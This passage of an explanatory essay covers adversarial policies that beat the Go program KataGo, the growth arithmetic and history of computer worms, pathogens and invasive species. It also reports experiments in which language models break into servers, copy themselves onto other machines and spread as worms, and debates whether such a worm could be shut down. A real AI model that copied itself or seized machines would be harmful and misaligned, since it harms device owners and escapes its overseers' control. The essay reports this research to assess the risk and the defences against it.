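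### A weak player that beats a strong one

A player with better general ability can still lose to a particular opponent. The clearest example comes from the board game Go, in which two players place stones and try to surround territory and each other's stones. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search then looks ahead. The amount of search is measured in "visits", the number of positions the program examines before each move.

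Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. These attackers could play only legal moves, but during training they could query KataGo's network to see how it would play in any position. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

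The researchers then gave KataGo a fixed rule against passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a second attacker with about 14% as much compute as was used to train KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move even on expensive home computers, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

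Both attackers lose to human amateurs. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "we've beaten them ourselves fairly easily". Yet the attackers beat KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so no single ranking of the players by strength can account for these results.

The attackers are not cheap heuristic agents in the strict sense. Each has a neural network and was allowed 600 visits per move, and the second took a great deal of computation to train. The method it found, the ring attack, is much simpler and can be put into words. A Go expert on the team learned it from game records and, without a computer, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Simple strategies that the researchers wrote by hand worked less well. One won almost half its games as white against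 the original KataGo, but none did well once KataGo had the rule against early passing.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

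Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested further repairs and trained new attackers against each. The table gives their results. The win rates are not directly comparable because KataGo searched more in some tests than in others, and more search usually makes it harder to attack.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
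| Practice on ring positions until December 2023 | A new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | A "gift" attack that does not use rings | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on both of those attacks until May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | The last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | An attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
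| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | A retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The ring attack that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits won 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research group FAR.AI. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% at 4,096 visits.

Who has the advantage depends on whether one counts the computing power the defender used to learn Go. The separately trained attacker took less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defender, but most of the defender's total went into learning the game. In the nine rounds of alternating training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and that the difficulty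 is defending against attackers who keep changing.

A network that plays better does not necessarily resist attacks better. The KataGo project announced a new, very strong network in its training log in April 2026, but it rates its networks by games against one another. Those ratings are weak evidence of how a network would do against an opponent that plays strangely, and the log includes no results against ring attacks.

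It is unclear how far the Go result applies elsewhere. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng and colleagues consider Go an easy place to build a robust system, since the rules are fixed and an attacker has few options. Human novices can learn to resist the ring attack from an explanation and then apply the lesson to rings of other shapes. KataGo saw a great many examples and still failed on new variations, probably because rings are rare in the games it plays against itself. This suggests that a simple attack is most dangerous to defences that are automatic, identical and slow to change, and much less dangerous where people can see what is happening and step in.

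### Adaptation across a population

The ring attackers kept up with KataGo's defences because researchers retrained them. An agent with a fixed rule cannot retrain itself, but a population of such agents can still adapt, as a lineage of viruses does, if copies differ and pass on their differences. Each agent then doesn't need the memory and computation to change its own rule.

Suppose there are ten million copies of an agent, and one in a million happens to carry a variation that gets past a new defence. Each ordinary copy now leaves half a copy on average in the next generation, while each variant leaves two. After *t* generations the population is about

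10,000,000 × (½)ᵗ + 10 × 2ᵗ.

After ten generations only about 20,000 copies are left, but just over half of them are variants, and after 20 generations there are again more than ten million copies. The defenders therefore have less than a day to find another defence if a generation lasts an hour, but two decades if it lasts a year.

The size of the population matters as much as its speed. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to get past a defence, a population of ten million almost certainly contains at least one such variant before the defence appears. With 10,000 copies, the chance is about 1%. Acting early against a small population therefore saves time and may also remove the population before a resistant variant has arisen. Selection can only make existing variants more common, so it works only if some variant can get past the defence. If that takes three changes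 that are useless separately, such a variant may never arise.

The process also works with computer programs. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) describes a system called Digital Red Queen, in which small programs compete to survive inside a simulated computer. In each round, a large language model writes new variations, and the system looks for a program that can compete against all the earlier winners. It also keeps good programs of many kinds so that it does not end up with copies of a single strategy. The programs are short and need little computing power to run, but the language model that varies them needs a lot to train and run.

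Biological populations gain variation almost automatically, through copying errors, but a computer worm with fixed code changes only when someone revises it. How long a heuristic agent stays dangerous therefore depends on where its new variations come from and whether they arrive faster than defenders can change its environment.

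## Programs and machines that copy themselves

A weak agent can do a lot of damage by copying itself. A computer worm is a program that spreads from one machine to another without help. A single copy is usually a nuisance at most, but a hundred thousand can jam a large part of the internet, even though each is as simple as the first. The worm keeps spreading as long as each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it.

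### How fast copies multiply

Suppose *N* machines share a flaw that a worm can use, and *I* of them carry a copy. Let β be the number of machines that each copy infects per day while nearly all the others are still free of it, and γ the fraction of infected machines that people clean per day. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts hit machines that already have it, so only the fraction 1 − *I*/*N* of them succeed. The number of infected machines therefore changes at the rate

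d*I*/d*t* = β*I*(1 − *I*/*N*) − γ*I*.

Early on, *I*/*N* is close to zero and the number grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/(β − γ) days (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). A copy lasts 1/γ days on average and infects β machines a day, so its reproduction number is β/γ. If this is below one, the worm dies out. If it is above one, the worm grows until new infections only just replace the machines that people clean. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the ceiling,

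*N*(1 − γ/β).

A worm with a reproduction number of 2 levels off with half of the vulnerable machines infected, and one with a reproduction number of 10 levels off with nine-tenths infected.

This equation assumes that a cleaned machine can catch the worm again, so epidemiologists use it for diseases that leave no immunity. If owners fix the flaw as well as removing the worm, *N* falls. The equation also assumes that every copy can reach every machine equally easily, which is rarely true of a real network.

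The Slammer worm of 2003 doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, one copy becomes 75,000 after 16.2 doublings, or two minutes and 18 seconds. A much slower worm that doubles every three days and starts on ten devices would need 17.6 doublings, or about 53 days, to infect two million if growth stayed exponential. In the full equation, growth slows near the ceiling. With a ceiling of two million, the worm has reached only half of it by day 53 and needs another nine or ten days to reach 90%.

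The two worms need almost the same number of doublings, but to stop Slammer by cleaning machines alone, people would have had to clean each one within about 12 seconds of infection. With the slow worm they would have days. They could easily waste that time, because after a month the worm would be on only about 10,000 devices. Three more weeks would take it past a million.

### Worms with fixed code

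Slammer shows how little a program needs to spread. It was 376 bytes long and had no information about where vulnerable machines were, so it sent itself to random internet addresses as fast as it could. Only about 75,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses, or one in 57,000, belonged to vulnerable machines. For the number of copies to double every 8.5 seconds, each copy had to try about 4,700 addresses a second, which is close to the average of roughly 4,000 that researchers measured.

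Slammer reached 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It contained no destructive instructions, but its traffic jammed networks, put cash machines out of service and delayed flights. This congestion also slowed the worm. Network operators then blocked the kind of traffic it used. Restarting a machine removed the worm, because it never saved itself to disk. Installing a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier kept it from coming back.

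The first worm to spread widely on the internet did more harm than its author seems to have intended. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released it in November 1988 with a check that was supposed to limit the number of copies on each machine. He set the limit badly, and so many copies built up that machines slowed to a halt. The worm is usually estimated to have infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, but this figure was a guess. Administrators disconnected their machines, and programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within days.

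In 2016 a program called Mirai infected home routers, security cameras and video recorders whose owners had never changed the factory password. The infected devices formed a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that an operator can command together. At its peak it had about 600,000 devices. That October, attackers used it to flood a company that directs internet traffic, and many large websites became unreachable for hours. Mirai's three creators later pleaded guilty in an American court, but by then one of them had published the code, and other people were running their own versions, which competed for the same devices.

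NotPetya, probably the costliest worm so far, caused over $10 billion in damage in 2017, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). It entered companies through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and then spread inside their networks. It usually disabled a machine within about an hour of infecting it, so each copy had little time to spread. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network from a copy of key data that survived on a machine in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the worm arrived.

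NotPetya's damage was about a thousandth of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic count as a global catastrophe. None of these worms is known to have killed large numbers of people. The WannaCry worm, also in 2017, disrupted hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. It spread to hundreds of thousands of systems before a researcher registered a web address that happened to work as its off switch.

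Guan and colleagues argue that people could stop worms like these because each worm could exploit only a fixed set of flaws. Once owners patched those flaws, the worm could no longer spread. But owners were often slow to patch. WannaCry and NotPetya both used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

### How quickly people clean up

Many cheap devices never get a patch. In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. The article also describes Kimwolf, a recent botnet that infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. For such devices *N* falls slowly, so the outcome depends mainly on how quickly people clean the infected ones.

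According to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, owners cleared 92% of Mirai infections within 14 days when internet providers quarantined the affected homes, and 74% when nobody notified the customers. Restarting a device removed Mirai, which probably explains why the second figure is so high. If the chance of clean-up is the same every day, the clean-up rate γ is 0.18 per day with quarantine and 0.096 per day without notification.

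The table applies those rates to the slow worm with two million possible hosts. It assumes that the worm doubles every three days when nobody notifies the owners, so β is 0.327 per day.

| Cleared within 14 days | Average length of an infection | Reproduction number | Doubling time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 10.4 days | 3.4 | 3 days | 1.4 million |
| 92% | 5.5 days | 1.8 | 4.7 days | 0.9 million |
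| 99% | 3.0 days | Just under 1 | It shrinks | None |

Quarantine at 92% makes the worm a good deal slower and smaller, but the infection is still permanent. Raising the figure to 99% makes the worm die out. A worm that doubled only every ten days when nobody notified the owners would die out even at 92%.

### Adding a language model

A worm with fixed code fails on any machine that differs from what its programmer expected. A language model might work out what to do on an unfamiliar machine, and since 2025 several groups have tested how much of the self-copying process small models can manage. Pan, Dai and colleagues (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025) asked 32 AI systems to copy themselves to a second computer. Palisade Research (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026) also had models break into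 the other computer. Guan and colleagues built a complete worm and released it in a closed network. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested cheap consumer devices and published a report on 12 October 2026. The table compares what each experiment required.

| Experiment | Did the model have to break in? | Did it copy itself? | Where did the copy run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | No, it had the login details | Yes | A machine with a data-centre processor |
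| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* | Yes | Open-weight models did; commercial models copied an open-weight one | The server it had broken into |
| Guan and colleagues | Yes | The agent program did; the language model only in a separate test | Servers, workstations and small devices |
| Anthropic | Barely, because the devices had no password | No, a very large model installed a small one | Simulated Android devices |

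Pan and colleagues tested 32 systems, each a model connected to software that let it type commands, and told each one to replicate itself. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 123 billion parameters. To succeed, a system had to transfer its own files, notice that the list of required software was incomplete, install what was missing and start a copy that answered a message. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. Qwen2.5-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters and can run on a mid-range home computer, succeeded three times, and a version with 32 billion parameters succeeded seven times.

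Ten trials are too few to estimate any one model's success rate precisely, since three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The pattern across models is better evidence. Success rose with a model's score on a general ability test (a correlation of 0.69), and no model below a certain score succeeded. The results show that some small models can do the work of a system administrator. But the researchers told the models to copy themselves and gave them login details and a suitable machine, so the experiment didn't test whether the models can find and take over other people's machines.

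The definition of a copy also matters. An earlier paper on two models, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), required that the copy have the same functions as the original, keep running and be separate from it. A copy that meets this definition may still not last long outside a test. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues therefore designed RepliBench, their set of replication tests, to include obtaining resources and staying on a computer for long periods. They found that five leading models passed many of the individual tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat.

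### Breaking in

Palisade Research tested models on web servers with one of four types of flaw. The model had to find the flaw, use it to get in and start a copy of itself there. A model with 27 billion parameters, running on a single data-centre processor, succeeded in 33% of attempts, according to the abstract in a forum linkpost to the paper. A larger model from the same family, with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in only 6–19%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says that the rate for Anthropic's best models had risen from 6% within 12 months.

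The 81% figure overstates how well such an agent would keep spreading. Opus 4.6 copied an open-weight Qwen model, not itself, so the copy would have only Qwen's ability. The targets were also easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, compares many of these test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He expects the results to look far less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring.

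*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes models that people deploy as worms from models that replicate on their own initiative, and accepts that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate. The lack of a motive matters less for cheap heuristic agents than for the AI systems people usually worry about. The Slammer worm had no motive and kept copying itself because that was all its code could do. A person can give a language model the same task in one sentence.

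### A worm in a closed network

The experiment by Guan and colleagues comes closest to a real outbreak. They built an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, workstations and small devices, and released one copy of their worm into it. The worm ran for seven days without human help, and they repeated the experiment 15 times. It used an unmodified open-weight model, published in 2025, that fits on one data-centre processor. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and launched copies on 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

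The worm took control of its target in 44% of attempts. When it failed, it was usually because the model wrote faulty code, even when it had chosen a sensible approach. Once the worm had control, it launched a working copy about 88% of the time, so roughly two attempts in five produced a new copy. It made up for its failures by trying again, often from another machine.

The worm infected only 62% of the network. Five attempts per machine would have infected more than 90% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. But some machines were too hard for the model, and new copies of the same model often failed in the same places.

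The researchers attribute much of the worm's ability to the fixed program around the model. This program divided the work into phases, kept notes on what had failed and gave the model technical information when it was needed. The model made so many errors when installing copies of itself that the researchers wrote tools to handle most of the installation, leaving the model to deal with the exceptions. Because people had done part of the thinking beforehand, the worm took more work to design, but a small model was enough to run it.

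The worm also exploited flaws newer than its model. Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, and let the worm look up published information about them. It took control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm with fixed code has fewer machines to infect as owners patch the flaws it uses, but a worm that can learn about new flaws can keep finding hosts after the old ones are patched.

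This flexibility makes the worm slow. It needed about five days to reach half the network, because the model has to produce hundreds of responses for each target. The number of infected machines at first grew roughly linearly, not exponentially, possibly because the copies shared a limited pool of processors, so adding copies added little computing power. The network was also too small to show much about growth, since 33 machines allow only five doublings.

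These runs are a poor basis for predicting spread across the whole internet, because they give no good reason to choose between exponential and linear growth. Going from one machine to half the network in five days means doubling about every 1.2 days, and at that rate ten copies would become two million in about three weeks. If the worm instead kept adding about three machines a day, reaching two million would take well over a thousand years.

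The experiment was also unusually favourable to the worm. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, none of the machines ran active defences, and every machine could reach every other. In the main runs, the worm didn't have to install its own language model, because the shared pool provided one. When the researchers tested installation separately, it worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the design as "a persistent, self-sufficient virus" in *Import AI 467*. That somewhat overstates the result, because the experiment never tested whether the worm could survive while people were trying to remove it.

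### Models on TV boxes

The worm in that experiment still depended on data-centre processors, which are expensive and usually looked after by their owners. To test whether much cheaper devices could run a model, Anthropic's researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters among them. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that speed, a 500-token response takes 21 minutes. The test shows that about $825 worth of neglected consumer hardware can run a fairly capable model, but only very slowly.

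In another test, a model with nine billion parameters had to get a language model running on nine types of hardware, from small developer boards to Mac computers and data-centre processors. It succeeded on eight. Copies of this model did better if they inherited notes from earlier copies, with their success rate rising from 45% to as high as 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. A population of such agents can therefore adapt by passing on what it learns, without anyone retraining the model, whereas viruses depend on chance mutations.

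The researchers then tested the whole sequence on eight simulated Android devices without passwords. Only GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, completed it reliably. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, too much to fit on the devices, so it ran on a separate server. It installed a model with eight billion parameters on each device, but neither that model nor any other that fits on the devices can continue the process alone. The process was not self-replication by the 2024 paper's definition, because the copies lacked the original's abilities and the spread depended on a server outside the network.

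Anthropic expects a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer to be capable enough to close this gap by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their historical rate. The projection is a rough guide because it uses a general index of AI capability rather than a measure of replication. Even capable small models would still be very slow on cheap devices. Anthropic estimates from the speed of the boxes that setting up a model on a new device would take 28–51 hours for the nine-billion-parameter model and 71–150 hours for the one with 26 billion.

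Tom's Hardware calculates that a single agent would need about 6,300 years to infect two million devices at 28 hours each. The figure is correct but makes the threat look more remote than it is, because every new copy would share the work. If each copy made another every 28 hours, ten would become two million in about three weeks. Failed attempts, clean-up and time spent looking for devices would all slow this down. Anthropic's researchers expect a doubling time of "days", and The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the network would keep growing only if each device infected enough others. Nobody has yet measured how many real devices each infected device would infect.

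Even a very large botnet of this kind would have little computing power. Anthropic estimates that a fleet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of the larger model, but that their combined output would match that of only about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre processors. Such a botnet would be a poor way to assemble a powerful AI, but two million devices can still flood a target with traffic, which takes no reasoning. Mirai did this with fewer devices. A worm might therefore use simple code for most of its work and a language model only on unfamiliar machines. Tom's Hardware considers such a hybrid more practical than running a model on every device.

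### Whether anyone could switch it off

Anthropic's researchers warn that a worm spread over millions of household devices would be hard to shut down because there would be no central point to switch off. They advise hardening systems against such worms and also preparing for "a world where they are here to stay". Schneier rejects this, telling Scripps News that the devices run on electricity and that the worm goes away if someone turns the power off. He also thinks talk of an unstoppable AI lets companies avoid responsibility for the models they build.

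Anyone can switch off a TV box, but most owners of an infected one wouldn't know they had a reason to. A worm that uses little of the device's capacity and leaves the television working could stay for months. Under the growth equation, defenders can stop the worm without switching off every device at once, as long as they keep cleaning devices faster than it infects new ones.

A language model makes a worm more adaptable but also easier to notice, because the model's files take up several gigabytes, while Slammer fitted into a single network packet. Internet providers could look for downloads of that size going to TV boxes, as Anthropic suggests. Manufacturers could also reduce the number of vulnerable devices by shipping them with safer settings, and the United Kingdom already bans default passwords. These measures would also work against worms with fixed code, but they are more promising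 against slow worms than fast ones, because nobody can identify and quarantine a household in 8.5 seconds.

The harm a worm can do also depends on what the infected machines control. Two million TV boxes can disrupt websites, but they can't directly injure many people. A worm's reproduction number measures how well it spreads, not how dangerous it is. NotPetya cost far more than Slammer because it destroyed data that large companies needed.

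### Machines that build copies of themselves

A computer worm can copy itself more easily than a physical machine can, because its hosts already contain processors, memory and power, and it only has to supply instructions. A physical machine has to find raw materials and energy and then build a new body. If it could do this with common materials, it would have the material for far more copies than a worm, which can spread only to vulnerable computers.

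The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea of self-copying machines famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined a microscopic machine that assembles a copy of itself from surrounding molecules in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion machines. In less than two days, they would outweigh the Earth if they didn't run out of chemicals. Drexler knew they would run out first, but the calculation shows how quickly doubling reaches a limit. His main concern was a replicator that could live off plants, animals and other natural materials, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

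In 2000, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated those limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. The most important limit he found was heat. He estimated that converting living matter into machines would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram, so faster conversion would release more heat per second. Freitas calculated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume the living world. By the same reasoning, finishing in ten months would roughly double the warming.

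Freitas concluded that people monitoring for such machines could detect them early enough to respond. This is reassuring about a sudden, invisible takeover but less so about smaller disasters, because replicators that stopped after destroying a few important crops would release far less heat and could still cause a catastrophe. Nobody has built these machines, so his energy figure is an assumption about their design.

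Drexler later changed his mind about how such technology would probably develop. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. A factory could make parts for more factories while staying fixed in place and relying on special materials and outside power. It could not feed on natural resources or evolve. They thought an accident was unlikely, because a dangerous replicator would be much harder to build and would bring little commercial benefit. They still thought such machines should be banned, but they were more worried that governments would use the technology to make ordinary weapons, which would be easier to build and attract more money.

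## What pathogens and invasive species show

Organisms already build copies of themselves from the matter around them, as Drexler's replicators were meant to do. Some organisms with little or no intelligence have killed tens of millions of people or driven other species extinct.

In the *Noema* article *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers use part of this record to reject the argument that a superintelligent AI would wipe people out because more intelligent species naturally do this to less intelligent ones. They reply that less intelligent species have often caused the extinction of more intelligent ones. Their one example is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago. The plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent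 than plants.

Richards and colleagues argue against one reason for fearing superintelligence by pointing out that organisms without a nervous system can help to wipe out animals that have one. The same fact shows that low intelligence doesn't make an agent harmless. The many species that humans have driven extinct suggest that high intelligence still makes a difference. Richards and colleagues partly reach the conclusion about simple agents themselves. They say that AI accidents that kill millions are more likely with flawed, "not-so-intelligent" systems, and they mention the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which sets off its bombs whenever a fixed list of conditions is met.

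The Devonian plants are a weak precedent because their effects took millions of years and they didn't act on the animals directly. Richards and colleagues list three ways one species causes another's extinction: competing for resources, hunting, and altering the climate or habitat. They leave out disease, the main way the simplest organisms have harmed people.

### Four cases

The plague bacterium killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351, or at least 25 million. It spreads partly by forming a plug in the gut of a flea. The flea starves, bites one animal after another and regurgitates bacteria into each wound. The bacteria only have to stick together, because the flea's ordinary response to hunger then spreads them. The epidemic also depended on people having no immunity and living close to fleas and the animals that carried them.

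Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected, and around 300 million people in the 20th century alone. It was at its worst in the Americas after Europeans arrived, because nobody there had been exposed to the virus before. Whole communities fell ill at once, leaving no one to fetch food or water. In Europe, most adults had survived the disease as children, so they could nurse the sick and bring in the harvest. The population of the Americas probably fell by tens of millions in the century or so after 1492, although other diseases, war and forced labour also contributed.

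The best-documented extinctions from disease are among amphibians. The chytrid fungus infects their skin, and its spores swim a centimetre or two through water to reach a new host. *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the disease contributed to the decline of at least 501 species. Of these, 90 are probably extinct in the wild and another 124 have lost more than 90% of their numbers. The fungus thrives on moist skin, in permanently wet surroundings and in hosts that did not evolve alongside it, but it dies when it dries out. It probably came from Asia, where the study found no reported declines, and people carried it to Australia and the Americas through trade.

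The brown tree snake reached Guam soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. Within about 40 years, ten of the twelve native forest bird species had disappeared from the island. A snake does much more computation than a fungus, but it needed no new tactics on Guam. It climbed trees at night and ate birds and eggs, as it had in its original range. Guam's birds had evolved without such a predator and had no defence against it. American agencies now use the snakes' simple feeding habits against them by dropping dead mice into the forest with paracetamol inside, which is poisonous to the snakes. The snakes eat the mice readily, but they still live across most of the island.

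### The dispute over the amphibian count

The figure of 501 species is less certain than it looks. Scheele and colleagues graded the evidence for each species. For about one species in nine, the evidence was expert opinion alone, and for fewer than one in twenty it included good surveys from before and after the decline. When Lambert, Womack and twelve colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the grades from the published data, more than half changed, and many fell from several lines of evidence to expert opinion only. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* (Heard, Smith and Ripp, 2011) had already reported a similar problem: researchers had confirmed clinical disease in only 14% of the threatened or extinct species that the official Red List described as at risk from chytridiomycosis.

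Scheele and colleagues (2020) defend the figure in their *Response to Comment*. They say that the data table held only part of their evidence, which also included 454 publications and the knowledge of specialists. Many declines happened before the fungus was described in 1998, so publications from that time suggested other causes. One from 1989 noted that Australia's corroboree frogs had declined during a drought, but later research showed that the fungus was involved.

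The critics have a good case that outsiders can't check the total, but they also write that the disease has "irrefutably harmed amphibians". The argument about simple agents doesn't depend on the exact number. Even if the fungus caused only one in ten of the 90 presumed extinctions, a microscopic organism would have eliminated nine vertebrate species. Habitat loss can't easily explain some of the worst cases. At least 14 frog species in Queensland died out or declined sharply in undisturbed rainforest streams, according to *Endemic Infection of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus in a Frog Community*.

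### Why disease rarely finishes off a widespread species

Most amphibian species infected with the chytrid fungus survive. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that researchers have tested 2,525 amphibian species for the fungus and found it in 1,375, far more than have died out.

One reason is that a disease spreads less as its hosts become scarce. Suppose it kills every host it infects. Let *N* be the number of hosts at the start and *S* the number still healthy. As in the growth model for computer worms, each infected host infects β others a day at first and lasts 1/γ days. If the survivors meet each other less often as the population thins out, each infected host causes

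(β/γ) × *S*/*N*

new infections. With a starting reproduction number β/γ of 4, this falls below one when only a quarter of the hosts are still healthy. The epidemic then shrinks, though the hosts that are already infected go on to infect some others. When it ends, the fraction *s* of hosts that have escaped is the solution of

*s* = e^(−*R*(1 − *s*)),

where *R* is β/γ. If *R* is 2, about 20% escape, which would be 1.6 billion out of eight billion people. If *R* is 4, about 2% escape, or 160 million. Even if *R* is 10, about 360,000 people never catch the disease. Real populations would probably have more survivors, because the formula assumes that everyone mixes evenly and some people live in remote places or would isolate themselves. An infection like this would be the worst catastrophe in history, but it would probably not kill everyone directly.

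A second reason is that a pathogen that kills quickly has less time to spread. In 1950 the Australian government released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. Mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, usually within two weeks. Within a few years, the most common strains killed 70–95%. Rabbits infected with these strains lived about three or four weeks, which gave mosquitoes longer to bite them. If an infected rabbit passes on the virus 0.2 times a day, a strain that kills in 12 days causes 2.4 new infections and one that kills in 24 days causes 4.8.

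This trade-off doesn't always make diseases mild. The strains that became most common in Australia still killed most of the rabbits they infected, and some later strains became more deadly again as rabbits grew resistant. The trade-off also doesn't protect the first victims, because selection takes time to favour strains that kill more slowly.

The third reason is that hosts evolve resistance. When researchers infected young wild rabbits with the same strain each year, the share that died fell from about 90% to about 25% in seven years. Resistance may also explain some of the amphibian recoveries, although Scheele and colleagues found signs of recovery in only 60 of the declining species. People reproduce too slowly for genetic resistance to help them much during a single epidemic, so they depend on acquired immunity, medicine and changes in behaviour. Vaccination had eradicated smallpox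 by 1980.

### When the limits fail

A disease can drive one species extinct if it can persist in another. The common eastern froglet carries the chytrid fungus with little harm and keeps passing it to the much rarer corroboree frogs that share its ponds, so the fungus doesn't die out as corroboree frogs become scarce. Similarly, Guam's snakes could eat lizards and rats when birds ran short, so they didn't starve when the birds were gone.

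Small populations are also in danger because an epidemic may leave too few survivors for them to recover. If 2% survive, a population of a million frogs has 20,000 left to breed, but a population of 200 has only four, and a dry summer could kill them. Scheele and colleagues found that declines were less severe in species with large ranges, probably because some part of a large range is too dry or too warm for the fungus. They add that extinctions are easier to confirm in a small area, which may exaggerate the pattern.

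Finally, some diseases keep spreading however few hosts remain. Mosquitoes that carry bird malaria, for example, seek out the birds they bite. In the simplest model of such a disease, each infected host keeps meeting the same number of hosts per day and infects β*S*/(*S* + *I*) of them, where *I* is the number infected. Dead hosts no longer count in the denominator, so they can't slow the disease. The ratio of infected to healthy hosts, *I*/*S*, then grows at the constant rate β − γ. If β is larger than γ and every infection is fatal, the healthy population shrinks towards zero.

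The cases in the table suggest that extinction usually requires more than one of these conditions. One case is Maclear's rat, which lived only on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. It disappeared within about ten years of the arrival of black rats in 1899, and DNA from museum specimens suggests that the species died out from a blood parasite that the black rats carried.

| Agent | Victims | Other hosts or prey | Victims' range | Outcome |
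|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plague bacterium | People | Rodents | Several continents | Mass death, then recovery |
| Smallpox virus | People | None | Most of the world | Mass death, then eradication of the virus |
| Myxoma virus | Australian rabbits | None that mattered | A continent | Collapse, then partial recovery |
| Chytrid fungus | Hundreds of amphibian species | Tolerant amphibians | Often a few mountains | Up to 90 extinctions |
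| Brown tree snake | Guam's forest birds | Lizards and rats | One island | Ten of twelve species lost from the island |
| Blood parasite | Maclear's rat | Black rats | One island | Extinction |

In all the extinctions and local losses, the organism responsible had another host or prey to live on, and its victims mostly lived in a small area. Plague could live in rodents, but people were too numerous and too widely spread for it to eliminate them. These organisms have therefore caused catastrophes among humans, but nothing close to an existential one. An exception would need a pathogen that could live almost anywhere and infect almost anything, as some biologists fear mirror bacteria could.

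### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. None exists yet, and evolution can't produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse all the molecules together, but scientists might eventually make one.

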